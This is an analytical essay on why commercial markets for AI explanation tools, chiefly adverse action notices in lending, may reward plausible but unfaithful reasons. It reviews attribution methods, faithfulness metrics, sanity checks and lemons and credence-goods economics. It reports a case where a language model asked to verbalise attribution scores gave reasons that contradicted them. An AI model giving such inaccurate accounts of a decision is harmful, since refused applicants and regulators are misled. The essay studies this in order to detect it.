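# Market incentives for plausible but unfaithful explanations in commercial AI products

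## What is sold as an AI explanation, and when is it faithful?

Companies that let AI systems make decisions about people often buy separate software to supply reasons for those decisions. Such software, or an equivalent feature of a larger program, is an explanation product. Lending is the clearest example, because US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its principal reasons or tell them they may ask for them. The federal regulator for consumer lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), publishes sample refusal letters, which lenders call adverse action notices, in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The sample for lenders that use a scoring system states that the applicant scored too few points and lists four reasons: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on their credit report.

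On a traditional scorecard, those four lines come directly from the arithmetic. A machine-learning model may use far more inputs, in combinations nobody specified, so the lender needs a method for reducing them to a short list. Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, an undated account by a US company that assesses borrowers with AI, describes the steps. The software scores each input for its share in the refusal. It adds up the scores of related inputs, such as inquiries over the past six months and days with inquiries over the past month, ranks the groups, and prints a prewritten sentence for those that counted most against the applicant. High balances usually count against a borrower, but Upstart notes that a complex model can mark a particular applicant down for low ones. A notice that blamed high balances would then look reasonable but be false,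 so the company checks each candidate sentence against the applicant's own figures before choosing.

### A sensible reason that is wrong

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found a mistake of this sort in a system they had built. They trained a credit model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and had a small language model explain its decisions. One applicant, a 34-year-old renter who earned $92,000 a year, wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model put the risk of default at 94%. The written explanation attributed this to the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture plans, roughly what a cautious loan officer might have guessed. But the scores given to the language model showed that age, income and the venture purpose had each slightly lowered the predicted risk. The size of the loan had raised it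 by far the most, and the explanation never mentioned it. This is a single case from a research system that was not for sale, so it gives no failure rate, but nothing in the explanation's wording would alert a reader to the problem.

The usual terms for what went wrong come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation's plausibility is how convincing people find it, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. The account of the $92,000 loan was plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. For example, under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official reading of the notice rule, if the scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of their car, the notice must include that reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to credit.

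A plausible explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random but meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would learn to trust the good-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had used. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they argue that plausibility is better understood as an incentive of the explainer than as a property of the explanation, which is close to a claim about markets.

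Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful one. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. A faithful explanation describes the model, which may differ from the truth about the borrower. Pratama and Tseng's model made almost no direct use of past defaults, because the lender's internal loan grade already reflected them. A notice that omitted past defaults would describe the model accurately but could still mislead the applicant about what had counted against them.

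### How the explanations are made

Most explanation products work post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces the explanation after the model has produced its output. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that this gives the user two complex systems instead of one. Nothing guarantees that the two agree. In their example, a notice might cite "employment stability" when the model has no such input.

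**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced this method, which explains one decision at a time. It takes the refused applicant's record, makes many slightly altered copies, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results. If f is the model, g the simple formula and z an altered copy, LIME picks the g that minimises

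Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the applicant and Ω(g) penalises formulas with many terms. The inputs with the largest coefficients in g become the reasons. Zest AI's *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025), a white paper from a company that sells credit models and explanations to lenders, likens this to explaining a curve by means of straight lines. Whatever the line misses, the explanation misses too, and Ω(g) drops the small contributors altogether. The copies are also random, so a second run can produce a different list. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this kind of uncertainty as something users should not overlook.

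*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a model gives an approved applicant a 10% risk of default and a refused one 40%, and the two differ only in card balances and late payments. Changing only the approved applicant's balances to match the refused applicant's raises the risk to 15%, while changing only the late payments raises it to 20%. If balances change first, they account for 5 points of the increase and late payments for the remaining 25. If late payments change first, they account for 10 and balances for 20. SHAP averages the two orders, attributing 12.5 points to balances and 17.5 to late payments, which add up to the full 30-point difference.

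Each additional input doubles the computation needed to do this exactly. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) needed 64 model runs per comparison for six groups of inputs; thirty separate inputs would take over a billion. General-purpose versions therefore estimate the result. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the original version made its estimates by assuming that inputs are independent of each other and that the model is linear. These assumptions are a poor fit for credit files, whose inputs are often related, and for models that lenders choose because they capture interactions between inputs.

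Shapley values can be computed quickly and exactly for models built from decision trees, and Zest AI relies on this when it tells lenders that its Shapley-based methods do not approximate the model. Zest may well be right about the arithmetic, but the choice of whom to compare the refused applicant with remains open. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had serious recent missed payments and was using 53% of their available credit. Missed payments were the main reason for refusal when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Comparing the same applicant with people who had narrowly passed with similar payment histories, and who used 27% of their credit on average, made card borrowing the main reason. The model was the same in both comparisons, and the shares assigned to the factors added up exactly each time.

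Some vendors train a simple **surrogate model** to imitate a complex one across many cases, then explain the surrogate. The software company H2O.ai described this feature in its datasheet *Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018). It fitted one linear surrogate to the main model's predictions for the whole training set and many more to its predictions for regions of that set. The company's current product page, *H2O Driverless AI*, still offers surrogate trees and a LIME variant alongside Shapley values and reason codes. When a surrogate's prediction differs from the original model's, the reasons given describe only the surrogate. The reasons can also be wrong when the predictions match, because two models can reach the same score by relying on different inputs. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) found that a surrogate of a credit-scoring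 network gave illogical reasons that would mislead consumers, and contrasted it with NeuroDecision, a commercial network whose reason codes come from the scoring model itself.

For an image, a **saliency map** colours each pixel by how much the model's output would shift if that pixel changed very slightly. A bright patch over a lung shows where small changes would affect the output, but not what the model identified the patch as. The map also cannot show that two regions mattered only in combination. It therefore shows less than its resemblance to a picture of the model's attention suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg treat such heat maps like any other list of scores, as claims about which parts of the input mattered that can be false.

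**Reasons written by a language model.** Two practices go under this name. In the first, a language model turns scores from SHAP or LIME into prose, as in the $92,000 case. Pratama and Tseng gave the model only the four strongest factors, which on average carried 72% of the total, and told it to translate and not to infer. They suspect that it relied on general beliefs about borrowers anyway. Their evidence has a weakness, since the scores were an average of SHAP and LIME, and the two methods ranked the inputs differently (LIME's top input came eleventh under SHAP). The audit therefore showed directly that the prose contradicted the scores, but only by inference that it contradicted the model being explained. Upstart uses language models more cautiously, having one draft the standard messages for a person to edit.

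In the second practice, the user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, and the chatbot generates more text. The legal scholar Nicholson Price, in a 2025 review on the academic review site Jotwell, remarks that trusting the reply "is another matter". The reply need not draw on any record of how the chatbot produced its first answer.

An inherently interpretable model doesn't need a second system to explain it. In the scorecards that Sudjianto and Burakov describe, each category of each characteristic carries fixed points that add up to the score, so anyone with the table can see where an applicant lost points. Because the points are fixed, using 85% of one's credit limit gets the same rating in a clean fifteen-year file as in a two-year file full of late payments. Vendors of complex models say this rigidity reduces accuracy, but that claim is disputed. Calling a model inherently interpretable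 also doesn't guarantee that its explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers had called attention mechanisms, a component of language models, inherently interpretable until other researchers cast doubt on the explanations they gave. Even with a scorecard, lenders have some choice over which reasons to give, because the CFPB lets them compare the applicant either with those who just passed or with all applicants.

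### Who buys the explanation, and who relies on it

Four parties want different things from the printed list. The vendor wants to sell, and the explanation often helps sell something else. Zest AI tells lenders that they cannot use the model at all if they cannot accurately tell consumers what triggered a refusal, so a bank needs an acceptable explanation before it can buy the more profitable scoring system.

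A company that buys an explanation tool wants to use its model and stay out of trouble. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a refused loan, their standard example. They argue that a bank that expects the applicant to use the explanation against it has no incentive to offer real insight and a strong one to make the decision hard to contest. They infer this from the bank's interests, without data on what banks do, and probably overstate it for lenders that fear regulators more than applicants. They also treat the developer of a system and the company using it as one party, because they think the two mostly share the same interests. A study of the market has to treat them separately, because one sells to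 the other.

A person refused a loan wants to know what to change, or whether to complain. An explanation that is merely plausible can harm them. The applicant in the $92,000 case, for example, might have spent a year trying to raise their income when asking for a smaller loan would have helped more. The regulator, the CFPB, wants reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces that demand partly to an old deterrence theory that lenders will be less inclined to discriminate if they must state their reasons. The theory fails if a lender can give an innocent reason in place of the real one.

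The buyer is usually not the person who relies on the explanation. When a bank buys the software, the applicant doesn't choose it or pay for it, and rarely sees more than four lines of its output. The bank may never learn that those lines were wrong. The harm falls on the applicant, whereas in most markets a bad product eventually annoys the customer who paid for it.

Whether this matters depends on what buyers do. They might reward faithfulness by testing for it and paying more for products that pass. They might ignore it, so that faithful and unfaithful products sell equally well and buyers choose on price, speed or how the dashboard looks. Or they might penalise it. Martens and colleagues give examples of why they might: an explanation can expose the income threshold a bank keeps secret, or show that an applicant would have got the loan had she been a man. If a more faithful product sells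 worse because of what its faithfulness costs or reveals, the market is selecting against faithfulness. That is a stronger claim than saying buyers ignore it, and it needs different evidence. The question throughout is which of these three responses describes the demand for AI explanations.

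## Can a buyer check whether an explanation is faithful?

A buyer can reward faithful explanations only if it can recognise them. It can't compare an explanation with a record of the model's reasons, because a complex model keeps no separate record of them. But it can test the explanation by experiment. For example, a bank can change one entry in a refused application, run the model again and see whether the score changes as the explanation implies. Researchers have built many measures of faithfulness on this idea, but Shanklin and colleagues showed that three of them can give contradictory results for the same explanations.

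### Three measures

Let s(x) be the model's score for the outcome in question, such as applicant x's predicted risk of default, and let R be the set of inputs that the explanation names as reasons. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for explanations of this kind:

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency measures how much the model's score drops when a tester keeps only the inputs named in the explanation. A small drop is good because it means those inputs were enough by themselves. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the tester removes the named inputs instead, which should be large if they were the real reasons for the score. DeYoung and colleagues designed both measures for text, where removing an input means deleting words. A credit file usually needs a value in every field, so the tester has to substitute one,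 such as the value for a typical approved applicant.

Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity for feature attributions, the explanations that give each input a number for its share in the output:

Infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of numbers and I is a change to the inputs. Multiplying each number by the change in its input and adding the results gives φ·I, the change in the score that the explanation predicts. The square brackets contain the actual change in the score. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so zero means every prediction was right.

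Shanklin and colleagues invented a model to show the conflict. It has four yes-or-no inputs and gives a score of 20 when all four are on. Turning off one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compared three feature attributions, treating the top two inputs in each as its named reasons.

| Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
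|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The explanation in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of changing any single input, but keeping only its two leading inputs leaves the model with a score of 1 out of 20. An invented model is enough to prove that such reversals can happen, but not to estimate how common they are in products. This model is not especially strange, since turning an input on never lowers its score.

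Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures of faithfulness in a common form and found that they define different quantities, so a more accurate measure would not settle disagreements among them. For example, a list of reasons for an applicant's high score can mean that the score would have been lower without those factors, or that those factors alone would have produced a high score. Shanklin and colleagues think faithfulness is incompletely specified, and that both readings stay open until somebody decides what the explanation is for. A buyer will therefore find it hard to interpret a faithfulness figure in a sales document without the formula behind it. A vendor could honestly report only the measure on which its product does well.

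### Which two reasons should the letter give?

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a procedure that Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices. The bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It compares the applicant's score with that of a reference profile that the model would approve, then divides the gap among the factors using baseline Shapley, a form of the SHAP calculation with a single reference profile. The score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a default risk of p, which rises with the risk. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares of the gap.

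Suppose an applicant has four problems. Delinquency (missed payments) adds 3 to the log-odds, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation (heavy use of available credit) add 4 together but nothing separately. The baseline Shapley calculation assigns the full 4 to whichever of history and utilisation switches to the applicant's value later, so each averages 2. A two-reason notice therefore names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either problem in the notice. If the utilisation figure were a mistake in the credit file, the applicant would have no reason to look for it.

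Shanklin and colleagues do not score rival notices for this applicant, but the arithmetic is short.

| Reasons in the notice | Fall in log-odds after correcting both | Log-odds the two add by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and utilisation | 7 | 3 |
| Short history and utilisation | 4 | 4 |

Comprehensiveness favours naming delinquency and utilisation, because correcting them removes 7 of the total 9.5. Replacing utilisation with short history would do equally well. Sufficiency favours delinquency and inquiries, the baseline Shapley choice, because utilisation adds nothing without a short history. Switching from log-odds to probabilities would not change which pair either measure favours, because each measure only compares one fixed score with another, and probability rises whenever log-odds rise.

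Using the infidelity metric produces yet another notice if the tester corrects one factor at a time. The attribution with no error would give 4 each to history and utilisation, 3 to delinquency and 2.5 to inquiries, so history and utilisation would be listed first. Correcting both of these factors gains no more than correcting one, so comprehensiveness ranks this notice last among all possible pairs.

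If a notice names only the factor whose correction would help the applicant most, it can leave out a large part of the reason for refusal. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the rule would attribute the penalty to neither. They leave open how to treat joint effects.

They are firmer about the reference profile, which they want close to the approval threshold because a notice explains why the bank refused someone it might have approved. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, though their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input. The choice matters because changing the comparison group was enough to change the main reason in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated case. US rules prescribe no single method, and the research organisation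 FinRegLab used different criteria when it tested commercial tools for these notices.

### Covering up part of a scan

Removing an input is harder with images because the tester has to fill the gap with something. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the choice of filler matters for saliency maps of breast MRI scans. Using a model that sorted scans into malignant, benign and clear, they covered the regions each map marked as most important, a few at a time. If a map is faithful, the model's confidence should drop quickly. They scored each run by the model's average confidence, where lower is better, and compared the results with those from covering regions at random.

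Covering random regions with black patches scored 0.355, and covering the regions chosen by the maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358. A hospital running this test would conclude that none of the methods was much better than chance. When the researchers excluded the regions from the model's internal calculations instead of blacking them out, random regions scored 0.512 and the two best maps scored 0.336. The researchers suspect that black patches look so unlike any real scan that they disrupt the model wherever they are placed.

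The paper also reports that the ranking of methods changed with the type of patch, but this evidence is limited because the same two methods led throughout and the gaps between them were within the margin of error. The model was right on only 57% of test scans, and the researchers do not know whether the ranking would hold for a better one. The drop towards chance under black patches is a more useful warning for a buyer than the change in ranking. Making the model ignore a region also requires access to its inner workings, which someone testing a sealed product may lack.

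The maps' appearance did not reliably indicate their scores. In a malignant case, most of the maps highlighted the lesion, as a radiologist would hope, but their scores differed substantially.

### Scrambling the model

A less ambitious test is meant only to catch explanations that have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made a saliency map for a trained image model, then replaced the model's learned settings with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output end, and remade the map at each step until nothing the model had learned was left. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the model learned. In a second version, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a new model to memorise the shuffled labels. A map that explains how images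 relate to labels should look different for that model.

Simple gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed as they should when the researchers damaged the model. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however bad the damage was. Those maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has no access to the model. This helps explain how an unfaithful map can be convincing, because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird". Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the positive and negative signs inside it no longer matched the original.

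Later work made the scrambling test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when the task is designed to control for this. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that maps of pure noise score very well, since one batch of noise never resembles the next. It also found that Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on the scrambling test, clearly beat several gradient methods in a test that covered parts of the image with a blurred copy and tracked the model's output.

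Part of Binder and colleagues' explanation is that scrambling the last layers leaves the early ones intact. If the early layers filter out a patch of grass, it can't affect the later layers, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after the scrambling. They accept that a good explanation should depend on what the model learned, but they object to using this test alone to choose or reject a method.

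Researchers still use the randomization test, but more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and reports that the maps from one method, SplitLRP, hardly changed when the model's last three layers were randomized. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) include failing this kind of test among the common ways attributions go wrong. Binder and colleagues point out that a method can also fail for reasons other than ignoring what the model learned. A hospital would still have good reason to question the vendor if a product's maps failed the test, but it would learn little if they passed. The vendor would probably have to run the test, because few buyers can overwrite the settings of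 a product they have licensed.

### What feature attributions cannot show

The applicant usually wants to know whether a change would help. Suppose a credit model uses only card balances and predicts a 30% risk for someone who owes $5,000, compared with an average of 10%. SHAP's numbers must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so balances get all 20 points. Balances would get the same 20 points whether paying off $500 would lower this applicant's risk, raise it or leave it unchanged.

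Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods whose numbers add up in this way and which, when a model merely sums separate effects, score each input as if it were alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. Suppose a user tries to tell from the numbers whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Let sensitivity be the share of rising cases the user detects and specificity the share of falling cases, each for the least favourable model. Then

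specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is what a coin toss achieves. The proof constructs, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution number, a model that has both. It can do so because the number also depends on how the model treats people quite unlike the applicant.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at identifying which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the model reacted to the input at all. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, though not on images, and nothing indicated in advance where they would work. The theorem does not apply to linear models or, strictly, to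 models built from decision trees, whose output changes in steps, but the card-balance example works just as well for tree-based models.

This is consistent with Zest AI's claim that it computes Shapley values exactly. The values can correctly divide the difference between two scores and still be useless as advice. Shanklin and colleagues describe this ambiguity, which affects a buyer directly because applicants may well read "high balances" as a suggestion to pay them down.

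Correlated inputs, which are common in credit files, also make faithfulness harder to check. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its core argument, verified with the proof checker Lean, starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different inputs. A bank might retrain its model and find that the leading reason in its notices has switched from one measure of borrowing to another. The switch alone would not show that either set of notices was unfaithful. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. Upstart and Wells Fargo already group related inputs to produce readable reasons, which may also reduce this problem.

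Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly instead of using an attribution. In their example, a hospital wants to know whether a model reacts to ten pixels where a watermark sits on an X-ray. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that do, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change faster than the inputs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, so the method suits a narrow question better than a general audit.

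### What a check takes

Whether a buyer can check an explanation depends mostly on their access to the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only a random batch of applicants with their decisions and explanations. A LIME-style explanation describes how the model behaves near one applicant, so the auditor needs other applicants from the same neighbourhood to test it. The number of cases the auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in that neighbourhood.

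In an artificial dataset they constructed, a linear explanation either misdescribes at least a sixth of its neighbourhood or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With thirty inputs, that is about one person in 69 trillion. They conclude that groups of users, such as refused applicants pooling their letters, can never guarantee that the explanations are sound. Their analysis does not cover Shapley methods, and they think some kinds of explanation can be audited when there are few inputs. A bank that can submit altered applications has a large advantage over such groups because it can create the neighbours it needs. It should make sure its contract allows these tests.

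The bank also needs realistic data to alter, and staff who understand that the numbers in an explanation describe the model rather than the borrowers. Even specialists confuse the two. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% contained conclusions about the world drawn from explanations of a model. In simulations where they knew the true effects, the two methods often got even the direction of an effect wrong, including when the model predicted well. A bank that checks explanations against what its loan officers know about borrowers would make a similar mistake. It would learn whether the explanations were plausible, and might reject a faithful explanation of a badly built model.

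Finally, someone has to choose a standard for faithfulness, and a published rubric may not supply one. Ye and Chen (2025), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, propose five criteria for judging explainability in credit risk: inherent interpretability, global explanations, local explanations, consistency and complexity. The five do not include fidelity, which Ye and Chen list as something they did not evaluate. A lender could therefore score a product on all five without testing whether the reasons it gives are accurate.

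The bank can still catch several failures easily. Comparing the notice with the model's list of inputs would expose a reason that the model could not have used. A simple script could have caught the false account of the $92,000 applicant by comparing the account with the underlying scores. Running LIME twice on the same applicant shows whether the reasons change by chance, and running a surrogate alongside the original model on past applications shows how often their predictions differ. To test a claim that an input raises or lowers the prediction, the bank can change that input and run the model again.

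Changing factors in pairs takes only a little more computation. With ten factors, a bank needs 55 extra runs per applicant to correct each factor alone and each pair together. In the example with short history and utilisation, it would find that correcting either factor lowers the log-odds by 4, and so does correcting both. It would then know that the two interact and that the notice omits both.

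The buyer would still not know how to divide those 4 points between them. More runs would not help, because experts disagree about the rule for dividing them. They also disagree about which reference profile to use, what to put in place of a missing input and how to rank inputs that move together. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method involves such choices, and that anyone who publishes attributions should state the choices they made. A buyer could ask vendors for the same information, which would at least let it compare two products on the same terms.

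## Why might a market favour explanations that only sound right?

A bank can catch some false explanations with a short script and a few dozen extra runs of its model. It may not bother, either because it doesn't care whether the reasons in its letters are accurate or because it prefers them to be inaccurate.

### Indifference and selection against faithfulness

Suppose two vendors offer a bank software that writes adverse action notices. Both products give tidy, readable reasons, but only one vendor has done the work of matching its reasons to what the credit model did. A bank that is indifferent to faithfulness would take faithful reasons at the same price, but it won't pay extra for them. It will buy whichever acceptable product is cheaper, so the careful vendor will have to skimp on that work or lose the sale.

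If the market selected against faithfulness, the bank would turn down the more faithful product even at the same price, because of what accurate reasons might reveal.

Unfaithful products would sell whether buyers are indifferent to faithfulness or have something to lose from it, so finding them on the market doesn't distinguish the two cases. Poor sales of a faithful product don't either, since the product may be expensive, slow or hard to read. A better test would offer buyers two products that match on price and convenience and tell them which is more faithful. Indifferent buyers would choose more or less at random, while buyers with something to lose would tend to choose the less faithful one. Another test would offer buyers a free check of the product they already use and record who refuses. A third test would compare lenders that buy the same kind of letter. If accurate reasons lose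 sales because of what they expose, the lenders with the most to hide should avoid them most.

### When buyers cannot see quality

The standard economic account of hidden quality, *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), is about used cars. It assumes that sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not. Good and bad cars then sell at the same price, which reflects their average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, so average quality falls and buyers offer less.

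In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. If the price is 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars change hands, even though each is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

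Akerlof's lemons model predicts that a vendor who spends money on making explanations faithful will be unable to charge for it and will stop. It also predicts that buyers will be wary, because they care a great deal about quality and know they might get a bad product, and that the market will shrink as a result. If banks buy explanation products readily and ask few questions about accuracy, indifference describes their behaviour better than the lemons model does.

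Buyers who do care can make good use of partial information. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had participants do tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, by themselves or by delegating to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score. Showing participants only the accuracy score helped them avoid poor systems, and the gain was enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though it shrank when poor systems dominated. Even when shown both scores, participants delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

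This is encouraging for anyone who wants vendors to publish faithfulness scores, but the setting had two favourable conditions that are usually missing when a bank buys an explanation product. Participants lost out themselves when they chose badly, and they learned a system's quality after using it.

### Quality that stays hidden after the sale

A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The term comes from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). Wine is not a credence good, because a customer who buys a bad bottle finds out on drinking it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes two types. In the first, the buyer cantell that a problem is fixed but not whether all the work was needed, as when a repaired car runs again but the driver doesn't know whether it needed the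 new part. In the second, the buyer knows what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. Explanations are closer to the second type, since an accurate explanation and a false one can look the same.

Darby and Karni were mainly concerned with experts who both diagnose a problem and sell the cure. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) recounts their 1973 argument that such experts keep prescribing unnecessary work even when they compete. It then models two repair shops that charge the same hourly rate and whose customers find a second opinion costly, and finds no equilibrium without fraud. Chiu and Karni designed the model for services with waiting times and caution against treating it as a general model of credence goods.

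A company that sells both a credit model and its explanations is in a similar position to the mechanic. If the model is faulty, a faithful explanation could reveal the fault, and the company could lose the larger sale. The bank could pay an independent tester for a second opinion, but it would need a reason to spend the money.

Research on credence goods also suggests that sellers treat expert customers better. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. If explanation products follow the same pattern, banks with their own modelling teams should get more faithful explanations than small lenders, perhaps even from the same vendor.

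### Would a check pay for itself?

A small model shows when a lender would gain from testing its explanation tool. The figures are illustrative. Let p be the chance that the tool is unfaithful, d the chance that a regulator or court catches the lender using an unfaithful tool, L the penalty, and c the cost of a check. Assume that a check always finds the problem and that fixing it costs nothing. Checking then pays only if

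p × d × L > c

With p = 0.4, L = $2.5 million and c = $50,000, checking pays only when d, the chance of being caught, is above 5%. If d is 2%, a check saves the lender $20,000 on average, less than half its cost. The lender would also pay at most $20,000 extra for a tool whose explanations were certain to be faithful, so a vendor who needs $30,000 more to build one would have no customer.

The formula leaves out the applicants' losses. Suppose an unfaithful tool misleads 10,000 refused applicants and costs each of them $100. The expected harm is 0.4 × $1 million, or $400,000, which is eight times the cost of the check. The lender has a financial reason to prevent this harm only to the extent that somebody makes the lender pay for it.

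So far the lender is merely indifferent. But a check can also create knowledge that the lender would rather not have. If the reasons turn out to be false, the lender may have to replace the tool, correct old letters and tell its regulator, and an applicant's lawyer may later obtain the test report. Let K be the total cost of a bad result. Checking now pays only if

p × (d × L − K) > c

With K = $500,000, the lender will pay for a check only if the chance of being caught exceeds 25%. Below 20%, it would refuse even a free check. At 10%, it would pay up to $100,000 to avoid one. An indifferent lender might turn down an expensive check but would have no reason to pay to avoid one.

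The extended model assumes that the lender cannot ignore a bad result and faces no penalty for not checking. A regulator that punished lenders for failing to check would make checking more attractive. In practice, many lenders may never work out whether checking is worth the money. A lender that has never thought about faithfulness behaves just like one that has decided checking is not worth the money, so a survey that only counts checks could not distinguish them.

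### Explanations bought for show

A company may want an explanation mainly to prove that it has one. Bordt and colleagues repeat a warning from Edwards and Veale, who study technology law, that a right to an explanation could encourage a "transparency fallacy". If the duty to explain becomes a formality, companies can appear to comply while the people they make decisions about gain little. Martens and colleagues worry that current explanations create an illusion of accountability and leave the true reasons for decisions without proper scrutiny.

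Under this account, the company is buying a record for its files, which must look professional and cover every decision. A false explanation meets those requirements as well as a true one, so buyers would ask vendors about formats, coverage and documentation but seldom about error rates. Sales would rise when a law takes effect, whether or not anyone tests the explanations. This behaviour is consistent with indifference to accuracy. Buyers would have a reason to avoid accuracy only if a test could discredit a record that otherwise looks fine.

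### What accurate reasons can expose

Bordt and colleagues expect a bank to prefer explanations that are hard to contest, because its interests are opposed to those of an applicant it refuses. They argue that the bank will usually find such an explanation, because there is no single true reason for a complex model's decision. A provider can manipulate explanations in its own interest, and a judge or regulator may have no principled way to choose among several defensible ones.

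The argument is strongest where experts disagree, for example about how to divide responsibility between two factors that interact. It is weaker for plain errors. The explanation of the $92,000 loan blamed factors that had lowered the predicted risk. That is wrong under any reasonable method, so a bank that gave such reasons would be taking a risk.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that inspectors don't need faithful explanations. Anyone with enough access to check a model's explanations can test its decisions directly, for example by comparing how it treats men and women. If regulators take this advice, they will put less pressure on companies to buy products that explain decisions faithfully. But an applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again would still need a letter that accurately explains the decision.

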